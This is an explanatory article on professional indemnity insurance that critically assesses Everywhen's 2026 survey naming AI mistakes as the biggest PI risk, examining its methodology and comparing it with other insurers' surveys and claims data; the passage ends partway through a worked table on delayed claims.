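# Everywhen's survey finding that AI is the biggest professional indemnity risk: how to judge it and act on it

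## Professional indemnity insurance and how it pays

In August 2026 the UK insurance broker Everywhen published a survey in which 41% of respondents picked AI mistakes as the biggest professional indemnity risk facing organisations, ahead of cyber risks at 35%. Everywhen saw the result as a sign of a significant shift in the risks of professional work, according to its release in Actuarial Post, *AI overtakes traditional concerns as the biggest PI risk*.

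Professional indemnity (PI) insurance covers a firm's liability to clients and others for faulty professional work. In the US it is called errors and omissions or professional liability insurance. The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the insurers' trade body, says in *What does professional indemnity insurance cover?* that it covers claims for losses that clients or third parties suffer because of a firm's negligent services or advice, even if the firm charged nothing. Many policies cover more than this. Lloyds Bank's *What is Professional Indemnity Insurance?* lists lost client data, accidental defamation and misuse of someone else's intellectual property, along with the legal fees of defending a claim.

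### Who buys it, and why some have no choice

Members of several professions must have the insurance to practise. The *Professional Indemnity Insurance (PII) Regulations* (2014) of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) require it for every member who has a practising certificate and works in public practice, however small their income. Law firms in England and Wales must buy it under the rules of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), and a firm that cannot find a policy must stop practising after a grace period. *Who needs professional indemnity insurance?*, by the insurer Hiscox, says that surveyors, engineers, financial consultants and healthcare professionals are also likely to need it because their industry bodies require it. Many others, including IT consultants and media companies, buy it voluntarily. The ABI suggests that people with no professional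 body ask their clients how much cover they expect.

Compulsory insurance mostly protects the client. Someone who wins damages against a small partnership with an overdraft will collect very little unless the firm is insured. Under the SRA's rules, the insurer has to pay the client even if the law firm misdescribed its business when it bought the policy, and can only seek reimbursement afterwards from the people responsible. *The advantages of solicitors' minimum terms and conditions*, by the broker Lockton, points out that no other profession automatically gets the same degree of certainty, so a rule about solicitors' cover may not apply to other professions.

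Everywhen's release lists the traditional sources of professional indemnity claims as incorrect advice, missed deadlines, negligence and contractual disputes. For example, an accountant might wrongly tell a client that a tax relief applies, or a solicitor might miss the deadline for starting a lawsuit. An engineer might specify a beam that is too weak, or a client might refuse to pay for a consultant's report because it falls short of what the contract promised. The categories overlap a good deal, since most missed deadlines are also negligent.

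### One claim from error to payment

In an invented case that doesn't involve AI, a solicitor acts for a company that rents an office. The lease lets the company leave early if it gives notice by 30 June 2026, but the solicitor puts the wrong date in the diary and sends the notice in July. The landlord rejects it, so the company has to keep paying for space it no longer wants and loses £200,000.

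The firm's policy runs from October 2025 to the end of September 2026. The insurer will pay up to £2m (the limit), and the firm pays the first £10,000 of a loss (the excess). The SRA requires a limit of at least £2m for any one claim, or £3m for certain kinds of firm, and leaves the size of the excess to the firm and its insurer.

In August the solicitor discovers the mistake. Nobody has complained yet, but the firm tells the client and writes to its insurer to describe what happened. Insurers use the term "notification" for reporting a claim, or circumstances that may lead to one. In January 2027 the client's new lawyers send a letter demanding compensation. By then the firm has switched insurers. Because the firm reported the circumstances in August, the claim falls under the old policy and the old insurer handles it.

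That insurer appoints lawyers, who assess whether the solicitor fell below the standard of a competent professional, whether the mistake caused the loss, and whether £200,000 is the right figure. In this case all three points are clear, and the claim settles for the full amount. The firm pays its £10,000 excess and the insurer pays the other £190,000. If the lawyers' bill is £30,000, the insurer pays all of it, because under the solicitors' terms the excess does not apply to defence costs. The wrong diary entry therefore costs the insurer £220,000 and the firm £10,000, plus whatever the next insurer adds to the firm's premium for a worse claims history. If the firm doesn't pay its £10,000 within 30 days, the client can ask the insurer for that too.

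The limit did not affect this payout, and it would not affect most claims of this size. If the loss had been £2.5m, the firm would have paid the first £10,000, the insurer the next £2m, and the firm the remaining £490,000, bringing the firm's share to £500,000. The insurer could also have reduced its share of the defence costs to 80%, because £2m is 80% of £2.5m. If the loss had been £8,000, the firm would have paid all of it, because that is less than the excess.

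These are solicitors' terms, so a partner in another profession should check each point against the firm's own policy, including whether the limit applies separately to each claim. Lockton's *Law firms* defines the limit as the maximum for one claim or for several, depending on the policy. If a single £2m limit covered the whole year, two unrelated claims of £1.5m each would leave £1m uninsured, before any excess.

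### Why claims can arrive years after the work

In that example, which insurer paid depended on the dates because PI cover is normally claims-made. A claims-made policy covers claims that clients first make while it is in force, whenever the firm did the work. Motor insurance, by contrast, covers accidents that happen during the policy year, even if the claim arrives later. The ABI gives the example of a firm that had PI cover in 2021, when something went wrong, but had let it lapse by 2022, when the client claimed. The firm has no insurance for that claim. Under the SRA's terms, however, a policy still covers a claim that arrives after it has ended if the firm reported the underlying circumstances in time.

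A claim can come long after the error because professional mistakes often go unnoticed until something tests the work. A defective contract clause does no harm while the parties get on, and a wrong tax return may look fine until the tax authority opens an enquiry. The ABI tells buyers that new claims can come in for up to six years after the alleged negligent act. Insurers and their lawyers call this kind of business "long-tail".

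Firms therefore need insurance that covers past work. ICAEW requires policies to include retroactive cover for work done in at least the previous six years. The SRA forbids insurers to set any cut-off date for past work. A firm that closes needs run-off cover, which pays for claims made after it stops trading. A law firm's last insurer must provide six years of run-off cover, unless a successor practice takes on responsibility for the firm's past work.

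An engineer who uses an AI tool to draft a report in December 2026 might face a claim over it in 2030, and the wording of the 2030 policy would apply unless the firm had notified its insurer of the problem earlier. Because claims can arrive years after the work, the current number of AI claims is a poor guide to the quality of current AI-assisted work. The law firm Browne Jacobson makes a similar point to insurers in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, saying that widespread use is still new and that nobody can dismiss the risk of later claims. That risk is a reason to be cautious about low claims figures, but it doesn't support any particular forecast of high ones.

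### PI and cyber insurance

A cyber attack on a firm can hurt its clients as well as the firm, and the two kinds of loss generally fall under different types of insurance. This explains how "cyber risks" could come second in a poll about professional indemnity even though insurers sell separate cyber policies.

Suppose criminals break into a law firm's systems and steal £150,000 of a client's money and £40,000 of the firm's own. The firm also pays specialists to restore its computers and repair its reputation. Its PI insurer would cover the client's £150,000, subject to the excess. The £40,000 and the specialists' bills are the firm's own (first-party) losses, and it would need a suitable cyber policy to recover them. The SRA's *Professional indemnity insurance (PII)* (2021), a consultation on cyber cover, made the same distinction and added that the firm should not expect its PI insurer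 to pay a data protection fine. The SRA confirmed this approach that October in *Cybercrime clause makes liability clear* (2021), after the insurance supervisor and the Lloyd's market had pressed insurers to spell out what they covered. Law firms do not have to buy cyber insurance, but the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, has called it a sensible precaution, according to Legal News Wales' *Cyber insurance guidance outlines how firms can be protected*.

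Accountants and surveyors have less reason than solicitors to assume that a PI insurer would replace the client's £150,000. By 2021, some insurers had adopted a model cyber clause from the International Underwriting Association, a London market trade body. The SRA rejected the clause for solicitors partly because it might leave a client's money uninsured after a cyber-attack.

An AI tool can put a wrong figure into a client's report without being hacked, and the complaint that follows is the familiar one about bad advice.

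### What generative AI does in professional work

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. Browne Jacobson write that lawyers use it for drafting, legal research and checking documents, while construction professionals use it to compile bids and reports and to plan schedules. It composes answers that fit the patterns it has learned, but nothing in that process guarantees that they are true. When it presents something false as fact, this is called a hallucination. Everywhen's *How AI and automation is driving liability* describes chatbots that give completely confident answers with no basis in reality. Notoriously, lawyers have presented judges with invented cases that had plausible parties and citations. An AI tool can also be wrong without inventing anything, for example when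 it accurately reports a valuation based on out-of-date data. In either case the firm is answerable for what it passes on because, as the broker WTW puts it in *AI isn’t just a tech issue* (2026), output from an AI tool is still the firm's own advice.

### What a broker does, and who Everywhen is

A firm can buy PI insurance directly from an insurer or through a broker. The broker finds out what the firm does, presents this to insurers, compares their terms and advises on the choice. It may also help with claims, but the insurer carries the risk and pays. ICAEW recommends that firms start early on renewal, take advice from a reputable broker or other adviser, and ask whether their broker searches the whole market, because some approach only a limited number of insurers.

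Everywhen is one of the largest brokers in the UK. It belongs to the Ardonagh Group, an international insurance broker based in London, and serves the group's small and medium-sized business customers in Britain. Ardonagh announced in May 2025 that Ardonagh Advisory would become Everywhen, in *Ardonagh launches new Everywhen brand at BIBA 2025* (2025), and the general insurance businesses began trading under the new name that November. Everywhen combines more than 35 older brands. The best known was Towergate, which dates from 1997 and grew through hundreds of acquisitions, according to Insurance Age's *Ardonagh GI businesses begin trading as Everywhen as rollout continues*.

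At the launch, Ardonagh said the business had more than 4,500 staff and over 100 offices. *Welcome To Our New Chapter*, on Everywhen's site, puts gross written premium at £4.8 billion. This is the total price of the policies Everywhen handles, and most of it goes to insurers, so it is a poor guide to what the broker earns. Kenning (2026), in *Ardonagh reveals advisory growth in year of Everywhen name switch*, reported from the company's filing that its income in 2025 was £576.04m, up 4.7% on the year before. Ownership could change. McGee (2026), in *Briefing*, cited unnamed sources who said Ardonagh might be open to a sale.

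PI is part of what the company sells. One of its businesses, Hera Indemnity, is a specialist broker that arranges PI cover for professional firms, according to Ardonagh Group's *United Kingdom*. Everywhen's article on AI liability ends by inviting readers to request a review of their PI insurance.

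## What Everywhen asked and what its figures can support

Everywhen asked businesses and professionals to name the biggest PI risk facing organisations today. AI mistakes were the choice of 41%, and cyber risks of 35%. Actuarial Post reports that another 23% chose compliance failures and 1% chose vendor failures. Everywhen's published text does not define any of these terms.

The story ran in the insurance press around 20 August. Captive International's *AI mistakes identified as biggest new PI risk for businesses* (2026) and Insurance Edge's *AI Errors Could Be Professional Indemnity Risk* have the same figures and nearly the same wording as Actuarial Post's report, so all three are evidently based on one press release and do not corroborate each other. Shahid's Law Gazette feature on solicitors' insurance gives 21% for compliance failures and omits vendor failures. The correct figure for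 compliance failures is probably 23%, because the four answers then add up to 100%.

### Neil D'Mello's argument

Most of the coverage quotes Neil D'Mello, a client director at Everywhen, on what the result means. D'Mello argues that PI risk has long centred on human judgement and that technology is starting to complicate this. Using a tool does not necessarily relieve a business of responsibility for the outcome, D'Mello says, so a firm that puts AI-generated information into a client's work needs to understand where it came from and keep checking it. The top two answers, AI and cyber, together account for 76% of responses, which D'Mello takes as a sign that businesses increasingly see their greatest professional risks as technological. D'Mello concludes that risk management and insurance have to keep up.

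Most of this doesn't depend on the survey. Checking AI output would be just as sensible if only 4% of respondents had chosen AI mistakes. The survey matters only for the claim about what businesses think, and the 76% is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Two of the four published answers were plainly about technology, so people choosing at random would have picked one of those two half the time. Anyone mainly worried about a colleague giving bad advice had no obvious answer to choose.

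The combined figure also merges problems that a firm has to manage separately. A second person reading every AI-drafted letter may catch a misstated tax rule, but keeping criminals out of the client account takes other measures, such as better passwords.

### What is missing from the coverage

None of the coverage gives the sample size, the survey dates, or how Everywhen found and questioned respondents. Everywhen does not seem to have published the questionnaire or a table of results. The coverage only paraphrases the question, so its exact wording is uncertain.

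"Businesses and professionals" could describe almost anyone with a job. A firm's IT manager and its senior partner might well give different answers on its behalf, so Shahid's statement that 41% of organisations had named AI mistakes may be no more solid than saying 41% of respondents had. Coverage of another Everywhen poll, about small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), has the same ambiguity. Insurance Age's *Everywhen reports ‘bleak picture’ for SMEs* says that 38% of SMEs expected economic uncertainty to affect firms most over the next year. Insurance Post's *Unstable economy biggest risk facing SMEs* describes the 38% as "respondents" giving a view about SMEs. The two descriptions agree only if everyone who answered was speaking for an SME.

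If Everywhen rounded in the normal way and counted everyone equally, the August percentages set a minimum for the sample size. At least one person must have chosen vendor failures, and one person rounds to 1% only in a sample of at least 67. The smallest sample that produces all four published figures is 69, with 28 people choosing AI mistakes, 24 cyber risks, 16 compliance failures and one vendor failures. The real sample may have been far larger, but the percentages don't show whether it was. In a sample of 69, AI's lead over cyber would have been four people.

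### One choice from a short list

Because the shares add up to 100%, each respondent probably had to choose one answer from a list of four. The answers in Everywhen's other polls also total 100%. Mitchell (2026), in *Cyber-attacks top risk for professional firms in 2026*, reported an April poll on the biggest risk facing professional firms, in which 65% said cyber-attacks, 18% economic pressures, 9% professional negligence claims and 8% regulatory changes. In the SME poll, 38% chose economic uncertainty, 31% rising costs, 24% AI and new technology and 7% cyber security. If the August list had a fifth answer, hardly anybody chose it. People may instead have been able to tick several boxes, with Everywhen reporting shares of all the ticks, since D'Mello refers to 76% of "responses", but this is less likely.

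Because respondents chose only one risk, the survey doesn't measure how strongly they felt. An accountant who is slightly more worried about AI mistakes than cyber risks counts the same as one who worries only about AI mistakes. The 41% also doesn't measure how many people worry about AI, because many of the other 59% may have ranked it second.

The results also depend heavily on the list of options. Cyber took 65% in the April poll, 35% in August and 7% in the SME poll. Everywhen asked about different things each time and offered different alternatives, so these figures don't show that businesses had stopped worrying about hackers. The 41% for AI mistakes depends just as much on the question and the three alternatives offered.

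### No option for ordinary human error

The August list's biggest omission is the ordinary professional mistake. Everywhen's own release lists traditional sources of claims, but none of them is among the four published answers. The mistake in the earlier example, where a solicitor put the wrong date in the diary, would not fit comfortably under any of the four.

Everywhen nevertheless concluded that people now see AI mistakes as a greater threat than compliance failures "and other established areas of professional risk". The figures support the claim about compliance failures, and they also put AI ahead of cyber and vendor failures. But they don't show how AI ranks against bad advice or missed deadlines, which is the comparison most readers would expect from Actuarial Post's headline about AI overtaking traditional concerns.

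A surveyor who was most afraid of getting a valuation wrong would still have had to choose one of the four answers. Some of these people may have chosen "AI mistakes" because it was the only answer that mentioned mistakes. It is impossible to say how many did, but it would not take many to change the result. If Everywhen had offered "mistakes by staff" as a fifth answer, and it had taken seven points from AI mistakes and none from cyber risks, cyber would have beaten AI by 35% to 34%. Mistakes by staff might also have beaten both.

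### Where the answers overlap

Suppose an engineering firm licenses an AI tool from a software company, and a faulty update makes the tool miscalculate loads. An engineer copies a result into a client's report without checking it. One respondent might call this an AI mistake and another a vendor failure. A third might call it negligence by the engineer, but the survey's list didn't include that. The release's own examples of AI risk include unchecked output that ends up in professional advice, where a person has failed as well as the software.

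Some respondents may have been thinking of a supplier's product when they chose AI mistakes, and others may have counted a cloud service failure as a cyber risk. The 1% for vendor failures therefore doesn't show that firms trust their technology suppliers.

The boundary between AI and cyber matters more to the ranking. A criminal using an AI-generated voice to impersonate a client and obtain a payment could count as either an AI risk or a cyber risk, and so could an employee pasting confidential papers into a public chatbot. Insurance specialists have trouble sorting these cases too. WTW warns that AI risks span PI, technology liability and cyber insurance, and often overlap. In a guide for risk managers, the insurer Chubb advises buyers to check how far cover for a "security failure" extends when AI contributed to it. The gap is six points, so AI and cyber would tie at 38% if only three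 respondents in every hundred moved from AI to cyber.

### Nothing to measure "overtakes" against

Actuarial Post's headline describes AI as "overtaking" traditional concerns, and Everywhen writes about a significant shift. D'Mello says businesses "increasingly" connect their greatest professional risks with technology. These are all claims about change over time, which need at least two measurements to support them. None of the coverage mentions an earlier survey that asked the same question.

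The April poll is a poor comparison because it asked about risks of every kind to professional firms, and AI was not among its published answers. Bolivar reported in *Professional firms face cyber cover gap despite rising threat concerns, Everywhen says* that cyber-attacks led that poll by more than three to one. A reader who compared the two polls might think AI had overtaken cyber in four months, when in fact Everywhen had only added AI to the list.

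Concern about AI has very likely grown, given how quickly firms have adopted it, but this survey provides no evidence of whether it grew, how fast, or what it displaced.

### Is a six-point lead large enough?

If Everywhen had questioned different people, the percentages would have differed slightly by chance. A reader can calculate how large this effect would be by assuming that Everywhen drew a simple random sample, in which everyone in the group it wanted to study had the same chance of selection, and that each person gave one answer.

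Give each respondent a score of +1 for choosing AI mistakes, −1 for cyber risks and 0 for anything else. The average score is then the lead of AI over cyber. If p1 is the share for AI and p2 the share for cyber, the lead is p1 − p2, or 0.41 − 0.35 = 0.06. The square of the score is 1 for everyone who chose AI or cyber and 0 for everyone else, so its average is p1 + p2, or 0.76. The variance of a single score is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Dividing by the number of respondents, n, gives the variance of the lead:

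(p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²) / n = (0.76 − 0.0036) / n = 0.7564 / n

The standard error is the square root of this, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. In percentage points, that margin is about 170 divided by the square root of n.

| Respondents | 95% margin on the lead | Range for the true lead of AI over cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±17 points | −11 to +23 |
| 500 | ±7.6 points | −1.6 to +13.6 |
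| 1,000 | ±5.4 points | +0.6 to +11.4 |
| 2,000 | ±3.8 points | +2.2 to +9.8 |

A negative number means cyber is actually ahead. The range excludes zero once there are about 800 respondents. With 500, AI would still be more likely to rank first, but a tie or a narrow cyber lead would remain plausible. Because 41% and 35% are rounded, the surveyed lead could be anywhere from five to seven points. The number of respondents needed to exclude zero could therefore be between about 590 and 1,160.

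Respondents who chose one answer could not also choose the other, so when chance raises one share, it tends to lower the other. The gap between the two percentages therefore varies more than it would if they came from separate surveys. People sometimes treat them as separate anyway, which gives a required sample of only about 500, and that is too low.

The 18-point lead over compliance failures is much more reliable, because a random sample of just over 70 people would be enough to distinguish it from zero.

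### A large sample would not cure a lopsided one

These margins all assume random selection, which business surveys rarely achieve. *2025 Actuarial Salary Survey Trends*, from the recruiter Actuarial Careers, includes a disclaimer that its respondents volunteered, so nobody can calculate a sampling error. If Everywhen's respondents also selected themselves, the table above does not apply to them.

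Suppose AI and cyber are level, each the main worry of 37% of professionals, but those who worry most about AI are 17% more likely than everyone else to answer a survey. The results would then show AI ahead by 41% to 35%, the same as Everywhen's result. Increasing the sample from 500 to 50,000 would not help, because the larger sample would have the same bias.

This is why it matters how Everywhen found its respondents. Other insurance organisations have published that sort of detail. The broker Gallagher says that, for its 2026 survey, Wakefield Research questioned 1,000 US business owners between 29 January and 10 February, using email invitations and an online form. In Britain, Public First's *Small Business, Big Risk*, commissioned by the ABI, describes a representative survey of 1,002 SME decision-makers. Like Everywhen, Gallagher and the ABI's members benefit when businesses buy more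 insurance, but readers can at least see whom the researchers questioned and judge how far to trust the answers.

### Opinions, losses and a broker's interest

Everywhen asked for opinions about risk. As far as the coverage shows, it did not ask whether anyone had lost money or faced a claim because of an AI mistake. People can worry about a risk before it causes losses, especially when invented court cases are in the news. Shahid's article quotes John Wooldridge of the broker Howden as saying there had been no significant AI-related claims to date, although Wooldridge expected this to change. The respondents may also have expected such claims in future, or they may just have been reacting to news coverage.

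"Biggest" is ambiguous as well. Some people will have taken it to mean the most likely kind of claim and others the most expensive. The question was also about "organisations", not the respondent's own firm, so somebody could have named AI without believing it was the biggest risk to their own firm.

Everywhen sells PI insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Cyber-attacks ranked first in its April poll, and its spokesperson used the result to argue that businesses should stop treating cyber insurance as optional. After the August poll, D'Mello said that insurance arrangements needed to keep pace with technology. The figures could still be right, and brokers talk to many firms and may notice a new worry early. But a company that promotes its products with surveys has some reason to choose questions likely to produce a striking result, which makes the missing questionnaire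 more of a problem.

### The survey at face value

If the figures are accurate, AI mistakes were the most common choice among respondents, ahead of cyber risks and well ahead of compliance failures. A few years ago, AI would have been an odd entry on a list of professional indemnity risks, but about two in five respondents chose it over hacking. A risk manager whose partners think of AI as a matter for the IT department could reasonably use the survey to start a conversation with them.

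The 41% doesn't measure the chance that a firm will face an AI claim, or AI's share of claims or losses, so a firm should not use it to decide how large a limit to buy, or to move money from checking deadlines to checking chatbots. It also can't be applied specifically to solicitors, accountants or engineers, because Everywhen has published no breakdown by profession. A broker who wants to quote the figure to clients would do well to ask Everywhen for the sample size and the full question first. Without those, an accurate description is "41% of respondents in an Everywhen poll of unknown size, choosing from what appears to be a list of four".

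### What a better questionnaire would contain

A more useful survey would not need to be much longer. It would include:

- Questions about the respondent's profession, job and size of firm, and about whether the firm buys PI insurance and uses AI in client work. People who use AI every day may see its risks quite differently from people who have only read about it.
- A definition of an AI mistake. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the Lloyd's insurance market, used this scenario for PI in a 2025 survey: "AI produces erroneous advice/service to clients, causing a loss." A definition should also say where to put a fault in a supplier's AI tool, and an AI error that an employee failed to catch.
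- The traditional causes of claims as separate answers, including wrong advice given without AI, missed deadlines and contractual disputes. "Something else" and "don't know" should be there too, and the order of the main answers should vary from one respondent to the next so that none benefits from coming first.
- Separate ratings of how likely each problem is at the respondent's own firm over the next year, and how much it would cost. A firm might expect frequent small AI errors and still fear one missed deadline more.
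- Questions about events. Has the firm found an AI error before work went out in the past 12 months? Has one reached a client, and did the firm notify its insurer or pay anything as a result? The answers would be incomplete, because people forget things and some errors have yet to come to light, but they would be closer to losses than a ranking of worries.
- The same core questions every year, put to people whom the researchers recruit in the same way. Only then could Everywhen say that one risk had overtaken another.

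The results should come with the full question wording, the survey dates, the number of respondents, how they were recruited, and any weighting used to make the sample more representative. Comparing professions would require a large sample. A random sample of 1,000 split evenly among five professions would have only 200 people in each, so the margin of error on a lead like this one would be about ±12 points within a single profession.

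## How the finding compares with other surveys and with claims

Other surveys also find that people in business and insurance worry about AI, but people who deal with PI claims have so far seen few that they can attribute to it. AI claims may be slow to appear, insurers may be recording them as something else, or there may be few to find.

### Underwriters in the Lloyd's market

The Lloyd's Market Association ran the survey closest to Everywhen's question. It included the PI scenario quoted earlier, in which AI gives a client wrong advice or service and causes a loss. In April 2025 the association sent its members 31 questions about AI losses. It offered 65 scenarios across ten classes of business, and members answered for whichever ones they knew about. By the end of September it had 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer takes on and at what price.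 It published results for the four most popular scenarios in January 2026.

Each scenario has a viability score and a magnitude score, both out of five, which the association multiplied to get an overall impact out of 25. PI scored 2.82 for viability and 3.8 for magnitude, giving 10.72, the highest of the four. An AI malfunction that takes down a company's computers scored 9.82, an injury to a passenger in a self-driving car 8.19, and a recall of defective products designed or made by AI 4.57. The Lloyd's Market Association's press release, *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), lists PI's top ranking as its first finding. But 10.72 counts only as "moderate" on the association's scale, and the association concludes in its full report that underwriters were only modestly concerned overall.

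The report's detailed discussion of PI gives slightly different scores, 2.73 for viability and 10.37 overall, but PI ranks first either way. Since 2.73 × 3.8 is 10.37, someone probably revised the viability score without updating it everywhere.

"Viability" is a slightly misleading name. The association calculated the score from answers about whether clients were using AI in the way described, how widely they were using it, and whether the AI was making real decisions. The score would go up if every accountant in Britain started using AI, even if they all checked its work perfectly.

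Of the underwriters who answered about PI, 58% thought a loss could reach the full policy limit, compared with 33% across all the scenarios. The association had told them to assume that the policy covered the loss. 89% judged clients' existing controls adequate, but a third answered "don't know" when asked whether clients were testing their AI systems properly. At least some underwriters must therefore have approved of the controls without knowing whether the testing was adequate.

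The association doesn't say how many people answered the PI questions, but it says that some scenarios drew up to 19 responses, and the published percentages fit 19 very well. The PI results include 16%, 37%, 47%, 58% and 89%, which match 3, 7, 9, 11 and 17 people out of 19. No smaller number of respondents could produce the 16%. So the 58% who feared a full-limit loss were probably 11 people. Even if the association had picked 19 underwriters at random, the share of all PI underwriters who fear such a loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

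The cyber percentages are mostly multiples of 12.5, which suggests eight or 16 respondents. PI's lead over cyber, 10.72 to 9.82, therefore comes from comparing the opinions of two small groups, each mainly judging a scenario in its own field.

Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer. Insurers see little of how clients use AI, and they had little claims data to go on. The survey is better evidence than Everywhen's of what specialists think about a defined PI event, but it is still opinion. It also can't confirm Everywhen's ranking, because every scenario involved AI. The "cyber" scenario was about malfunctioning AI rather than hackers, and none was about an ordinary human mistake. The association did comment on human mistakes in its report, suggesting that relying on AI may be much like relying on junior staff to prepare tax calculations or legal research, though the scale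 may differ.

### Allianz, Clyde & Co and Gallagher

Cyber ranked above AI in a much larger survey, the *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026). Allianz Commercial, the corporate insurance arm of the German insurer Allianz, questioned 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025, including customers, brokers, and Allianz's own underwriters and claims experts. Each person could name up to three of the most important business risks for the year ahead. Cyber incidents came first with 42% and AI second with 32%. They also ranked first and second in the UK.

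AI had ranked tenth the previous year, with 10%. Unlike Everywhen, Allianz Commercial repeats its survey every year, so it has some basis for saying that concern has grown. Part of the jump may come from a change of label, because the 2025 category was "New technologies", which gave AI only as an example, but the new name is unlikely to account for all 22 points. "AI" here also covers much more than professional mistakes. The examples Allianz gave respondents were trouble with implementation, liability and misinformation, so a finance director worried about deepfakes and a solicitor worried about invented case law would both have chosen it. Of the respondents, 44% answered for companies with annual revenue above $500m.

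The law firm Clyde & Co, which defends professionals against negligence claims, has also surveyed the UK professional indemnity market. In late summer 2023, it found that 68% of more than 60 insurers thought professional firms' use of AI was increasing risk, according to Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers raise AI worries*. The figure was 72% in Clyde & Co's *Professional Indemnity Market Report 2024*, which appears to be the latest edition of the survey.

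The increase from 68% to 72% means little, because four percentage points among 60 people is two or three of them, and the 2024 edition included brokers as well as insurers. It is more useful to know that about seven in ten agreed in both years that AI adds some risk. They could agree without thinking it adds much, though, and Clyde & Co noted in the same 2024 report that PI premium rates were falling faster than experienced people in the market had expected.

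In February, Gallagher (2026) published its third annual survey of AI adoption, which is separate from its survey of US business owners described earlier. According to Gallagher's UK release, the pollster Opinium questioned 1,250 business leaders in the UK and other countries in November and December 2025. The main challenges they reported were data protection and errors. Of the 200 leaders in the UK, 56% were concerned about a loss of common sense through using AI tools and 55% about greater exposure to cyberattacks and fraud, but 93% saw AI as an opportunity.

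Gallagher also asked insurance professionals which kinds of policy they expected AI losses to fall on. *Classes of business insurance professionals expect to see losses emanating from AI* puts cyber liability first at 33%, followed by product liability at 30% and employment practices liability at 23%. PI comes fourth at 21%, in a combined category with errors and omissions and directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers company leaders against claims over how they run the business. Technology errors and omissions is listed separately at 17%. Some of the London underwriters who gave PI the top score might have answered Gallagher's question the same way, since a risk can be the worst AI problem for a small group of specialists and a middling one across the whole industry.

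The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, asked companies about generative AI specifically. Their most common concern was again cybersecurity, followed by the risk that AI mistakes would harm customers or partners and lead to claims. This is close to Everywhen's top two in reverse, although the Geneva Association's cyber category referred to the extra risk that AI creates.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they judged | Result |
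|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhen | Businesses and professionals, number unknown | Published August 2026 | The biggest PI risk | AI mistakes 41%, cyber 35% |
| Lloyd's Market Association | Mostly underwriters, probably 19 on PI | April to September 2025 | How viable and how costly a loss from wrong AI advice is | 10.72 out of 25, "moderate" |
| Allianz Commercial | 3,338 customers, brokers and insurance staff | October and November 2025 | Up to three top business risks of any kind | Cyber 42%, AI 32% |
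| Clyde & Co | UK PI insurers, joined by brokers in 2024 | 2023 and 2024 | Whether AI makes professional work riskier | 68%, then 72% |
| Gallagher | Insurance professionals, number unknown | Published February 2026 | Which policies AI losses will fall on | Cyber 33%, PI and related lines 21% |

Everywhen's is the only one of the five surveys that ranks AI mistakes above cyber attacks, and the only one in which respondents chose between the two as PI risks. That ranking might be right for PI but not for business in general. A hacker can stop a factory for a month, which is a disaster for the manufacturer but doesn't usually lead to a claim against its accountant. None of the five surveys compared how serious AI errors are with how serious ordinary human errors are.

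### Few AI claims so far

Ten months after the Risk Barometer ranked AI second, Allianz Commercial reported in a November 2026 press release that, based on current claims data, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026).

That list covers every kind of commercial insurance. A single factory fire can cost more than many negligence claims, so AI could be a serious problem for PI insurers and still be far outside the top 20. The AI claims Allianz describes are mostly from other lines of insurance. They run into millions of euros, and include vehicle accidents allegedly caused by defective AI safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. According to the release, these cases could cost the insurance industry around $100m. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims,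 Allianz Says*, takes this to mean $100m each.

There is more direct evidence about solicitors. Howden's John Wooldridge reported no significant AI-related claims. Frank Maher, a partner at the law firm Keystone Law, told Shahid he had seen only limited exposure, mainly the risk that a court would order lawyers to pay costs after they cited cases that an AI tool had invented. Both expected more claims in future. These are two people's impressions, without numbers, but Howden is a broker and hears about its clients' claims, so Wooldridge would probably have noticed a large one.

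Claims against solicitors still come mainly from familiar areas of work. Shahid reports Howden's figures for July 2026, which show that commercial and residential conveyancing produced the most notifications, although both had been falling since 2020. Notifications about wills, trusts and probate were rising, as estates became more valuable and families more inclined to dispute them. In Lockton's 2025 data, reported in an earlier article by Shahid, residential property ranked first, commercial conveyancing second and private client work third.

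These figures can't establish whether conveyancing is a bigger risk than AI, because brokers sort claims by the type of work, and AI is a way of doing the work. If a solicitor misses a restrictive covenant because an AI summary left it out, the claim is recorded as conveyancing, just as it would be if a trainee had missed it. A firm can use the figures to decide where to concentrate its checking, but not to work out how many of the mistakes began with a chatbot. The figures also cover only solicitors. Accountants, surveyors and engineers would need figures from their own insurers, ideally sorted by what went wrong.

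One result from Gallagher's survey seems to point the other way, but it is quite possible that AI-related PI claims are still rare. One in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered a loss or claim from AI-related risks in the past year, and insurance covered just over half of these, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A broker with 300 clients would count towards the one in five if a single client had a problem, and the question included every kind of insurance as well as uninsured losses.

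Howden reports few claims but warns of more. Its *Top 5 claims risks for Law Firms in 2026* includes AI, along with anti-money laundering rules and property work, and has a separate entry for people who use AI to conduct their own lawsuits. The list is a forecast rather than a count of what has gone wrong.

### How much could delay explain?

Allianz thinks the low numbers are misleading. Its *AI Risk* (July 2026) described the claims picture as relatively calm but warned that losses have tended to lag behind the adoption of a new technology. PI claims are slow to arrive anyway. In 2025, Lockton's Brian Boehmer told Shahid that some of the largest recent losses on solicitors' policies date from so long ago that insurers may start to ask for claims records going back 15 years or more.

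Widespread use of AI is recent by comparison. The share of UK businesses in Gallagher's survey that had introduced it in parts of their operations rose from 20% in 2023 to 39% in 2024 and 49% in the latest survey. Most of the AI-assisted work that professionals have done is therefore less than three years old.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a group of firms does 2,000 AI-assisted jobs in 2023, 4,000 in 2024, 5,000 in 2025 and 6,000 in 2026, and one job in 100 eventually leads to a claim because of an AI error. Of the claims from each year's jobs, 10% arrive by the end of that year, 30% by the end of the next, 55% by the end of the third and 75% by the end of the fourth. The real pattern varies by profession.

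| Year of the work | Eventual claims | Share arrived by end of 2026 | Claims arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 75% | 15 |
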